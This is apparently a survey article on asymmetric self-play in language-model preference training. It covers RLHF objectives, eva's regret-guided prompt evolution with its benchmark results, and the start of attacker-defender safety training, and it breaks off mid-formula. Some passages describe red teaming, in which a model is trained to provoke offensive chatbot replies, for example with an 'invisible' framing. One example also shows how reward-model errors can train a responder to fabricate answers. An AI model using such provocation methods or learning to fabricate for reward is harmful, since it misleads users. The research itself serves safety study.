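# Asymmetric self-play between prompt generators and responders in preference training

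## Preference training and the idea of a second model that writes the prompts

Preference training is the stage of building a language model in which the model learns from judgements about which of its answers are better. The model receives a prompt and writes one or more responses, a judge scores or ranks them, and an update to the model's weights makes the preferred responses more likely. People usually compile the list of prompts before training begins. In asymmetric self-play, a prompt generator instead writes, selects or rewrites prompts during training, based on how well the responder, the model that answers them, is currently doing. The generator and responder are both policies, which in reinforcement learning are rules that assign a probability to each possible action. For a language model, the actions are stretches of text. The two policies adapt to each other as training goes on,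 and a single network can play both parts.

### How preference training works

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern when they turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that predicts which output a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered a further set of prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the language model to earn higher scores. People preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

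The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 training prompts. Most came from customers trying out earlier versions of the model, but contractors wrote the prompts for the first version because it had no earlier customers to draw on. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the ranking and reinforcement steps with comparisons from the newest model. Repeating them produces new responses and rankings, but no step selects prompts based on what the model still gets wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the result as a one-step problem in which a prompt is drawn from a dataset, the response ends the episode, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

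The reward model usually rests on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt $x$ depends only on the difference in their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. With $r$ in hand, the standard training objective is

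$$\max_{\theta}\; \sum_x \mathcal{D}(x)\,\Big(\bar r_\theta(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the fixed prompt distribution, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\bar r_\theta(x)$ is the average reward of its responses to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has drifted from the frozen copy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on that drift. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The penalty restrains only responses, so it would not stop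 a second policy from writing prompts unlike any the reward model has seen.

The objective has a known solution, and it has an odd consequence for the whole subject. For each prompt the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The distribution $\mathcal{D}$ has dropped out. With unlimited capacity and unlimited training, it would not matter how often each prompt came up, so long as it came up at all. Prompt choice matters in practice because a real network shares its weights across prompts, trains for a limited number of steps, and meets prompts after release that were never in $\mathcal{D}$. Any argument for a clever prompt generator has to run through one of those three facts.

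Three algorithms for pursuing this objective are common. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), samples responses from the current model and computes an advantage for each, meaning how much better it scored than expected. The update raises or lowers the response's probability based on its advantage, but the gradient drops to zero once the ratio of new to old probability has moved past a narrow band around 1 in the desired direction. A critic, an extra network typically as large as the model being trained, estimates the expected score.

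Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), gets rid of the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and grades them on a curve. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the advantage of response $i$ as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

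Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, does without both the reinforcement learning loop and the separate reward model. They solve the formula for $\pi^*$ backwards, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. When one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, the awkward constant $Z(x)$ cancels. That leaves an ordinary classification loss on pairs, with $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one:

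$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big),$$

where $s(y)$ is the reward that the policy itself implies, apart from the constant that cancelled.

Training is online if the current model writes the responses as it trains, and offline if they come from people or from earlier versions of the model. PPO and GRPO are online. DPO in its original form is offline, though online variants exist. According to Lambert, several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead of DPO, but many teams use DPO anyway because it is much simpler. The terms online and offline refer only to the source of the responses, so an online run can still take all its prompts from a list that is years old.

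### Two complaints about fixed prompts

*Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts* (Ye, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) makes the most direct case against fixed lists of prompts. It argues that they are inefficient because they treat all prompts alike, even though a prompt's usefulness changes as the model changes.

If GRPO samples eight responses to a prompt and all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A learned reward model rarely produces exact ties, but near-ties may be worse. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, and when that is tiny, trivial differences are scaled up to full size, so an easy prompt can add noise. Low variance can also mean that one response in the group solved a hard problem, and Lambert points out that those prompts may carry some of the most valuable signal. In DPO, each pair's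 weight in the update shrinks as the model learns to rank the two responses correctly, so pairs it already ranks correctly contribute less to training.

Ye and colleagues also complain that learning stops once the model has learned all it can from the set. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. When they stopped updating the model that wrote practice problems, the prover quickly saturated its problems. Saturation is harder to define for open-ended chat than for proofs, which either pass or fail, because a reward model's score has no obvious ceiling and can keep rising for bad reasons, such as flaws in the reward model.

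A developer could address either complaint without a second policy, by collecting more prompts or skipping the ones the model has mastered. A generator is justified only if it works better than these simpler remedies.

### Symmetric and asymmetric self-play

Self-play is an old idea. Programs for checkers, backgammon and Go all improved by playing against themselves. Those games are symmetric, meaning both sides have the same task, and zero-sum, meaning one side's gain equals the other's loss.

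Self-play in preference training can also be symmetric. Two policies, often the current model and an earlier copy, answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer, and the model trains toward it. One natural goal is a policy that wins at least half the time on average against any opponent, which the literature on learning from comparisons calls a von Neumann winner. But the prompts still come from outside the game, so their distribution stays fixed, as Ye and colleagues observe.

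In asymmetric self-play, one player sets a problem and the other solves it. The responder's goal is to get a good score from the judge, but it is less clear what the generator should be rewarded for, a difficulty that chess and Go never had. If the generator is rewarded whenever the responder does badly, it can write impossible or nonsensical prompts, while rewarding it whenever the responder does well will lead it to ask trivial questions, such as what two plus two is. Researchers had tried several solutions before anyone applied asymmetric self-play to preference training of language models.

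### Precursors, 2017 to 2023

Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, are the usual starting point. They worked with agents in simple simulated worlds and split one agent into two policies, Alice and Bob. Alice sets a task by doing it. She takes some actions, stops, and hands over control; Bob must then either undo what she did or, if the world resets, repeat it. With $t_A$ and $t_B$ the time each of them takes, the rewards are

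$$R_B = -\gamma t_B, \qquad R_A = \gamma\max(0,\; t_B - t_A),$$

where $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. If Bob fails, $t_B$ takes the value of whatever time remained in the episode.

With a limit of 30 steps and $\gamma$ set to 1, if Alice spends 5 steps on a task that Bob fails, $t_B$ is 25 and she earns a reward of 20. If she spends 12 steps on a task that he fails, $t_B$ is 18 and she earns 6. If Bob matches her time, she earns nothing. She therefore does best by setting the simplest task that Bob cannot yet do, and that task gets harder as he improves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argue that in a small deterministic world, if neither policy can gain by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium), Bob must have learned the quickest route between any two states.

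As a control, Sukhbaatar and colleagues tested an Alice that moved at random in a corridor of 25 positions. It helped Bob early on but later held Bob back, because a random walk seldom goes far and so Bob never encountered a long journey. The trained Alice began with easy tasks and lengthened them. A rival group suggested that the scheme was inherently unstable. Sukhbaatar and colleagues replied that this analysis assumed a sudden jump in Bob's policy, which they thought unlikely in practice.

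In this scheme, Alice has already done the task, so it is known to be possible in an environment that can be reset or reversed. Language models lack this guarantee, because a model can write a question without showing that it has an answer.

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, found a substitute for that guarantee. Their generator lays out whole environments, such as mazes. Random layouts rarely contain interesting walls, and a designer that earns reward for the agent's failures tends to put the goal where nothing can reach it. So they added a third policy. The protagonist is the agent they care about, the antagonist attempts the same maze, and the designer's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's:

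$$\text{Regret} = U(\pi^{A}) - U(\pi^{P}).$$

In this method, called PAIRED, the designer earns no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail and the difference between their scores is zero. To earn a reward, it has to find mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist cannot.

Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's current reward. PAIRED uses the antagonist's reward as an estimate of the best achievable one. This estimate is imperfect. A solvable maze that defeats both agents also scores zero, so PAIRED passes over it until one of them improves. Dennis and colleagues tie random layouts to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, pure adversaries to Wald's maximin rule, and PAIRED to Savage's minimax regret. They also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimizing worst-case regret selects a policy that does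 so too, provided that the gap between success and failure rewards is large compared with the spread of rewards within each. Ye and colleagues' system, eva, applies regret to chat prompts.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) introduced language models as question-writers in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. They had one language model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier flagged offensive replies. Half a million questions from an untuned model drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. They then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning to provoke such replies, with a KL penalty to keep its questions varied. At the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of the questions drew offensive replies, but 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot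 would do if it were invisible. A somewhat stronger penalty produced questions about as difficult and diverse as those of paid human adversaries.

This setup trained only the question-writer. The chatbot never trained on the attacks, so it never learned to resist the "invisible" trick, and training did not push the question-writer to find another. Later safety work trains both models, one as attacker and the other as defender.

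The other partial version of this idea is Evol-Instruct, the method behind *WizardLM* (2023). It starts with 52,000 instructions and has ChatGPT rewrite each of them over four rounds. Five of the six rewriting operations make an instruction harder, such as by adding a constraint or more reasoning steps, and the sixth produces a new, rarer instruction in the same domain. ChatGPT is instructed to make the result only "a bit harder" each time, and a filter discards failures. ChatGPT also writes the answers, and a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters is trained to imitate them. This model was compared with Vicuna, which was trained on real user conversations, using equal amounts of training data. Its win rate among human raters was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the WizardLM team's own test set and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's test set.

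So rewritten prompts can be good training material, at least for imitation. But the method picks among the six operations at random, with equal probability, regardless of LLaMA's performance. The closest thing to a difficulty signal is a rule that discards an instruction if ChatGPT's reply is short and contains the word "sorry". This rule can catch prompts that are too hard for ChatGPT, the teacher, but the method has no way to detect prompts that are too easy for LLaMA, the student.

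Papers variously call the prompt generator a creator, challenger, proposer, teacher or attacker, and the responder a solver, student or defender. The judge may be a reward model, a classifier, a prompted language model or a simple rule.

| Work | Prompt generator | Responder | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sukhbaatar and colleagues | Alice | Bob | time taken |
| Dennis and colleagues | environment adversary | protagonist, with an antagonist for comparison | the environment's own reward |
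| Perez and colleagues | red LM | target LM (not trained) | red team classifier |
| *WizardLM* | Instruction Evolver | the fine-tuned LLaMA | none; an Instruction Eliminator filters prompts |
| Ye and colleagues | creator | solver | reward model |
| Bailey and colleagues | Conjecturer | Solver | Lean checks proofs; a Guide model rates problems |

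## The view that prompts should be evolved toward the responder's estimated regret

Ye and colleagues argue that a prompt is worth training on if the responder could do much better on it than it does now, and that the generator should write new prompts by varying the ones where that gap is large. Their system, eva (for "evolving alignment via asymmetric self-play"), came out of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. They posted the paper in October 2024, and the machine learning conference ICML published it in July 2025 as *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. The published title no longer mentions self-play, and the conference slides, *Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving for RL of LLMs* (2025), mention the game theory only in an "optional remark" at the end. This suggests that little of eva depends on the theory, though the theory does explain eva's design.

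### The objective and the game

Ye and colleagues replace the fixed prompt distribution $\mathcal{D}$ with a policy $\pi_\phi$ that produces prompts, and call the resulting problem open-ended RLHF (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). It is a bilevel problem, meaning that one optimization sits inside another:

$$\phi^\star \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{R}\big(\pi_\phi, \pi_{\text{true}};\, \mathcal{D}, \theta^\star(\phi)\big)$$

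$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta^\star(\phi) \in \arg\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The lower line is the familiar objective, with a penalty $\mathbb{D}$ for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$, except that the prompts come from the generator. The upper line selects the generator using the score $\mathcal{R}$, which should be high when training on the generated prompts produces a responder that does well on $\pi_{\text{true}}$, the prompts people will send. The set $\mathcal{D}$ only provides optional seeds.

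If someone knew $\pi_{\text{true}}$, the generator could simply imitate it. Since nobody does, Ye and colleagues treat the problem as a decision under ignorance and adopt minimax regret, the rule that Dennis and colleagues had applied to mazes. With the usual sign, and with $\pi^\star$ as the best possible responder,

$$\text{Regret}(\pi_\phi,\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^\star(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\Big].$$

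(Ye and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and later take the absolute value, which is equivalent.) The generator picks prompts to make this number large, and the responder trains to make it small. As with the mazes, impossible and trivial prompts both score low, so the generator favors prompts that are hard for this responder but answerable. Ye and colleagues add that, under mild assumptions, the responder at a local Nash equilibrium has the smallest worst-case regret it can locally achieve. This property is attractive when we don't know what users will ask.

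In the nested problem, taken literally, the generator maximizes the regret that remains after the responder has trained on its prompts. A responder with enough capacity and training would have no regret left, so every generator would look equally good, for the same reason that $\mathcal{D}$ drops out of the ideal solution in ordinary preference training. Eva avoids this by repeatedly measuring the current responder's regret, writing prompts, and training for a while before measuring again.

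### Estimating regret from a handful of responses

Nobody has the best possible responder to compare with. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent for this purpose. Ye and colleagues draw several responses from the one responder they have and let the best of them stand in for the optimum. They call the estimate a prompt's informativeness:

$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i)\ \text{ (offline)},\qquad \text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum_i r(x,y_i)\ \text{ (online)}.$$

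Offline training uses the gap between the best and worst responses, and online training uses the gap between the best and the average, because those choices gave the best results. Both versions keep the intuition behind regret. The gap is small when a prompt is so hard that all the responses are poor, or so easy that they are all good. A wide gap means that the responder can produce a good answer but doesn't do so reliably.

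The estimate measures the spread in scores among sampled responses, which can differ from regret. If all the responses share the same misconception, the gap is near zero while the true regret may be large, much as PAIRED estimates low regret for a maze that neither of its agents can solve. Best minus worst is also sensitive to a single bad draw. Suppose good responses score 1 and bad ones 0. The best-minus-worst gap is 1 whether the responder gets a prompt right five times out of six or only once. Best minus average gives 1/6 and 5/6, which is closer to what regret means.

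Ye and colleagues justify the offline version separately, arguing that DPO trains on exactly that best and worst response and that a wide gap between the two marks a pair the ideal policy would separate sharply. They suggest that prompts with such pairs make training more efficient and help it generalize, which they call the contrastive curriculum hypothesis.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, using a simplified model in which every prompt and response has its own parameter. They compared picking response pairs at random with always picking the pair whose current implied reward gap is furthest from its target. For a single prompt with $|\mathcal{Y}|$ possible responses, each random step removes on average a fraction $1/|\mathcal{Y}|$ of the remaining squared error, while each targeted step removes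 at least $2/|\mathcal{Y}|$. Targeted picking therefore needs less than half as many steps, and in a simulation with ten responses it needed about a sixth as many. But it requires knowing the true distance between the current model and the optimum, and Eva's score does not account for how well the model already tells the two responses apart.

### The algorithm, step by step

In the main offline experiments, the responder trains for one ordinary round on 10,000 prompts before eva begins.

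1. The responder writes six responses to each of the 10,000 prompts, and a reward model scores them.
2. Each prompt gets a weight equal to its best score minus its worst.
3. Eva draws a quarter of the prompts, 2,500, with probability proportional to weight.
4. A language model rewrites each of them through four successive steps, using templates from Evol-Instruct. The in-depth templates make the prompt harder, and the in-breadth template asks for a new one in the same domain.
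5. A new training set combines rewrites and originals in a ratio of 80 to 20.
6. The responder answers the new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the best and worst answers to each prompt form a pair for DPO.
7. After training on those pairs, the cycle starts again from the new prompt set.

One example from Ye and colleagues starts with a request for a distributed transaction manager in C#, with pseudocode first. The early rewrites add communication protocols, comments and unit tests. The fourth changes the topic to a flowchart and Java code for managing services in the cloud.

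This example uses invented scores to show how the weights behave, with four responses per prompt instead of six to keep it short.

| Prompt | Scores | Best minus worst | Chance per draw | Best minus average | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of France | 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.87 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.02 | 7% |
| Plan a week of vegetarian dinners for four on $80 | 0.85, 0.60, 0.50, 0.45 | 0.40 | 80% | 0.25 | 83% |
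| Write out my grandmother's bread recipe | 0.15, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.03 | 10% |

Suppose eva draws the dinner plan prompt. An in-depth rewrite might add that one of the four people is allergic to nuts and that no meal may take more than half an hour. An in-breadth rewrite might ask for a month of packed lunches instead. The responder answers both new prompts. If its answers to the harder dinner plan score 0.80, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.30, DPO trains it to prefer the 0.80 answer to the 0.30 one. If its answers to such prompts later score from 0.78 to 0.84, the gap between the best and worst shrinks to 0.06, and eva mostly draws other prompts.

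The online version does all this during training, in batches of eight prompts. The main online algorithm is RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. A buffer holds the rewritten prompts, and training has three phases.

In the warm-up phase, the responder trains only on the original prompts. After each batch, eva takes the four prompts with the highest informativeness and adds four rewrites of each to the buffer. At 16 per batch, the buffer reaches its capacity of 3,200 after 200 batches. (The appendix gives 400, which doesn't fit its other figures.) In the mix-up phase, half of each batch comes from the original prompts at random and half from the buffer, by weight. New rewrites enter the buffer, while the oldest prompts and those the responder has trained on drop out. The bootstrap phase begins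 when the original prompts run out. From then on, every prompt comes from the buffer, and eva writes only two rewrites for each of the top four, so eight new prompts replace the eight just used. Ye and colleagues also tried drawing a quarter or three quarters of each batch from the buffer, but an even split did best in the longer runs.

### A generator that does not learn

The generator in eva draws prompts by weight and rewrites them using a language model with fixed instructions. Training updates the responder to reduce its regret but does not update the rewriter to increase it, whereas the result about Nash equilibria concerns two players who both optimize. Ye and colleagues say they avoided direct gradient ascent on regret because it can make training unstable, and they list trainable generators as future work.

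The rewriter also sees only one prompt and a template, not the responses, their scores or what the responder got wrong. Ye and colleagues name this as the method's main weakness, and add that working from a single prompt at a time may limit variety. In the dinner example, the responder's bad plans might have failed on cost, but the rewriter could just as easily add a nut allergy. The offline version doesn't check whether a rewrite has high regret before training on it. An earlier method for game-like environments, which Ye and colleagues describe in their own review, does check this and keeps only the new levels that pass.

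So eva adapts by choosing which prompts to rewrite. This makes the game looser than the theory suggests, but it also makes eva easy to add to an existing training pipeline. The rewriting templates matter somewhat. Across four rewriting methods, the same responder's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, ranged from 57.2% to 60.6%, and a method that asks for greater complexity scored highest.

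It also matters which model rewrites the prompts. The appendix lists gemini-1.5-pro as the default Gemini model and Gemma-2-9B-it, the responder's starting point, as the default open model. When Gemini rewrote the prompts, the process relied on a much larger model, so the term "self-improvement" is not fully accurate.

### Results on Gemma-2-9B-it

The responder in the main experiments was Gemma-2-9B-it, Google's open 9-billion-parameter chat model. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 prompts written mostly by people, and each iteration used 10,000. The judge during training was ArmoRM, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model.

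Ye and colleagues used three evaluation benchmarks graded by GPT-4. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against answers from an older version of GPT-4. MT-Bench scores responses in 80 two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the grader's bias toward long answers.

| Training | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) |
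|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 41.3 | 8.57 | 47.1 |
| DPO, 10,000 prompts | 51.6 | 8.66 | 55.0 |
| The same, then one round of eva | 60.1 | 8.90 | 55.4 |
| RLOO, 10,000 prompts | 52.6 | 8.68 | 54.2 |
| RLOO with eva, 10,000 prompts | 57.3 | 8.87 | 55.0 |
| RLOO with eva, 20,000 prompts | 60.5 | 8.96 | 57.1 |
| RLOO with eva, 30,000 prompts | 62.4 | 9.09 | 61.0 |

Eva raised a small open model's Arena-Hard score from 51.6% to 60.1% with DPO and from 52.6% to 62.4% with RLOO. At the time, this put the model above Claude 3 Opus and near Gemini 1.5 Pro. With three other offline algorithms, a round of eva added between 3.2 and 8.4 points.

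In both headline comparisons, eva gets more training than the baseline. The 60.1% model had a second round of training after the one that produced the 51.6% model, and a second round on new human prompts reached 59.8%. The 62.4% model trained on three times as many prompts as the 52.6% model, although all of them derive from the same 10,000. With equal numbers of training prompts, RLOO with eva scores 57.3%, 4.7 points above the baseline and about half the headline gain.

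The DPO gain also depends heavily on the benchmark. On AlpacaEval, the raw win rate rose from 51.7% to 55.5%, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 0.3 points, while average response length grew from 651 to 733. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025), a later method for writing synthetic prompts, had the same problem, because generated instructions tend to be more complex and so draw longer responses, which judges in DPO training often favor. Some of the Arena-Hard gain with DPO could therefore come from longer responses. Length explains the RLOO gain less well, since the length-controlled rate there rose by 6.8 points.

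Two more rounds of eva with DPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 60.1% to 62.0% and then 62.2%. Ye and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the slowdown, including that the responder may struggle to produce any good answer to the harder prompts and that the reward model may no longer score them correctly.

### The drift toward mathematics and code

Over three rounds, a growing share of eva's prompts concerned mathematics and programming. The prompts also became harder. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the original prompts 2.90 out of 5 for complexity and the three evolved sets 3.84, 3.92 and 3.98. Its ratings for prompt quality rose from 3.18 to 3.73. Ye and colleagues interpret these changes as a curriculum that arises from the responder's weaknesses.

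The change in topics supports this reading better than the change in complexity. Most of the rise in complexity came in the first round, and a rewriter told to complicate prompts would cause such a jump regardless of the responder's strengths. But the templates mostly keep a prompt within its domain, so a shift between domains probably comes from the sampling weights. In the original UltraFeedback prompts, the category with the lowest average reward also had the widest gap between best and worst responses, so eva would draw from it more often.

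It is less clear whether the responder got better at mathematics. Its MT-Bench ratings for mathematics, coding and reasoning rose over the rounds. But on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with definite answers, accuracy went from 24.6% to 24.3% after a round of eva with DPO, and from 24.8% to 25.4% with an algorithm called SPPO. This is possibly because ArmoRM scores how good a solution seems and doesn't check the answer, so the responder may have learned to lay out its working better without getting more problems right.

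### Dependence on the judge

Eva uses the reward model both to choose which prompts to rewrite and to decide which responses to prefer. Its theory assumes that the reward model is perfect and stays fixed. To test a better reward model, Ye and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter ArmoRM with a 27-billion-parameter model from Skywork. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 55.4% to 56.1% and the Arena-Hard score from 60.1% to 60.3%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 8.90 to 8.75. With SPPO, replacing a 0.4-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one raised Arena-Hard from 58.9% to 60.2% and AlpacaEval from 51.9% to 52.7%.

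They conclude that eva scales with the quality of the judge. It is plausible that a better judge helps, but they compare only two pairs of judges, and the differences are mostly small. Their tables also don't include a run of plain DPO with the larger judge, so a better judge might help any training method just as much.

The grandmother's recipe shows how a judge's mistake can spread. Suppose one of the four responses invents a warm, detailed recipe, and the judge gives it 0.60 instead of 0.15. The gap between the best and worst scores becomes 0.50, and the prompt's chance in each draw jumps from 10% to 53%. Eva then writes more prompts like it, and if the judge repeats its mistake on those, DPO trains the responder to make things up. Huang and colleagues found a real case of such a mistake in a dataset built from UltraFeedback prompts. The prompt asked what Zulu soldiers were called, with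 "No answer" as the required reply if the passage didn't include the name. The name wasn't there, but the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct "No answer". A best-minus-worst score would mark this prompt as highly informative.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that eva can write prompts unlike any the reward model has seen, and they suggest continuing to train the reward model as the prompts change. They kept the reward model fixed in their tests.

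### A partial replication

The nearest thing to an independent replication is also the work of Huang and colleagues, who rebuilt eva as a baseline for a method of their own. They trained Gemma-2-9B-it and Llama-3-8B, Meta's open chat model, and each model rewrote its own prompts, so no larger model helped. They also kept the prompts with the widest gaps instead of drawing by weight, because they found too little guidance in the original paper on how to do the draw. Besides DPO they used SimPO, a variant that needs no reference model. Every run began with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, to which they added either 10,000 more or 10,000 evolved ones. These are the win rates on Arena-Hard, in percent:

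| Responder and algorithm | First 10,000 only | Plus 10,000 more from UltraFeedback | Plus 10,000 from eva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 23.6 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, DPO | 46.0 | 56.4 | 56.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SimPO | 24.2 | 28.5 | 32.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SimPO | 45.2 | 53.5 | 55.9 |

Evolved prompts clearly help a model that would otherwise have only the first 10,000 prompts, even when the model writes them itself. They are about as good as extra UltraFeedback prompts under DPO and better under SimPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, however, eva scores below the extra UltraFeedback prompts in three of the four rows.

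Huang and colleagues also tried reversing the order, having the model rewrite prompts first and then using the gap to choose which rewrites to keep. This addresses the complaint that eva uses its rewrites without checking them. The reversal raised the Arena-Hard score from 55.9% to 61.0% with SimPO on Gemma, but lowered it from 35.0% to 31.4% with DPO on Llama, and made almost no difference in the other two cases. Checking the rewrites may help little when the gap is noisy.

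### Later methods

A wide gap between responses may also arise because the prompt is unclear, which eva doesn't account for. *Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) addresses this possibility by repairing prompts instead of making them harder. The responder writes two responses to each prompt, and if the lower score falls below a threshold, GPT-4o grades the prompt for clarity, completeness, answerability and four other qualities, then rewrites it to fix any faults. The cycle can repeat up to three times. Both methods would select a prompt with one good response and one terrible one, but eva would add a constraint to it, while Lee and colleagues' method would make it less ambiguous.

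They also argue against using very bad rejected responses, which best minus worst tends to select, because DPO quickly learns to rank such pairs and they then add little. On 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, repair raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate of a Llama-3-8B model trained with DPO from 11.9% to 18.8%. The gains were smaller and more mixed when the model generated new training data over several rounds. When a reward model supplied the labels in that setting, the win rate on one of the three benchmarks fell from 47.0% to 44.3%.

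Other successors train the generator, which the original method leaves untrained. *SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) uses GRPO to train a generator that adds constraints, such as a required format, to a seed instruction. The generator's reward is the share of constraints that the responder fails to satisfy, but a filter gives zero reward for contradictory or invalid instructions. The generator and responder train in turn, with one frozen while the other learns. Frozen copies of the latest responder serve as filter and judge.

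Over three rounds, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters improved from 73.9% to 78.6% on IFEval, a test of following explicit constraints. When the generator was not trained, the model reached 75.9%. This is direct evidence that training the generator can help, at least when an instruction can be split into separate requirements. The generator's reward is highest when the responder fails every requirement, although Ren and colleagues say it leads the generator to the edge of the responder's ability. An impossible instruction that passed the filter would therefore receive the full reward, whereas under eva's measure it would receive almost none.

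*Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the generator's weights fixed but gives it the feedback that eva's rewriter lacks. At regular intervals, the system samples twenty graded training cases: ten of the worst, five of the best and five at random. A model diagnoses what went wrong in each case, including faults in the task itself, and a second model call uses the diagnoses to rewrite the generator's instructions.

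## The view that safety training is a zero-sum game between attacker and defender

A generator rewarded for the responder's failures tends to write impossible prompts, which is why eva rewards regret instead. This is less of a risk in safety training, because a harmful request always has at least one acceptable response, a refusal. The simplest reward can therefore work, in which the generator gains exactly what the responder loses. The generator, called the attacker, writes prompts meant to draw a harmful response. The responder, called the defender, tries to respond safely, and a safety classifier usually acts as the judge.

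### The case against fixed attacks

Developers usually wait until a model is finished, have people or programs find prompts that break it, and then train it to withstand them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, argue that this harms both attacker and defender. An attacker that trains against a frozen model overfits to that model's flaws, and the defender can only react to attacks that someone has already found. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), drawing on their work at OpenAI, argue similarly in *GPT-Red* that collections of attacks are limited in size, so a model soon learns their patterns and stays vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also starts from the brittleness of static attack sets.

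The defender also stops learning from a fixed list of attacks once it can handle all of them. If the attacker is learning too, it no longer gets rewarded for an attack the defender has mastered, which pushes it to look for another.

### GPO: two models and one objective

Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, turned this into a full training method called GPO, for game-theoretical preference optimization. It uses separate models for the attacker $\pi_\phi$ and the defender $\pi_\theta$, with a single objective:

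$$\max_{\theta}\,\min_{\phi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_\phi}\big[\,\bar r_\theta(x) - d(x)\,\big].$$

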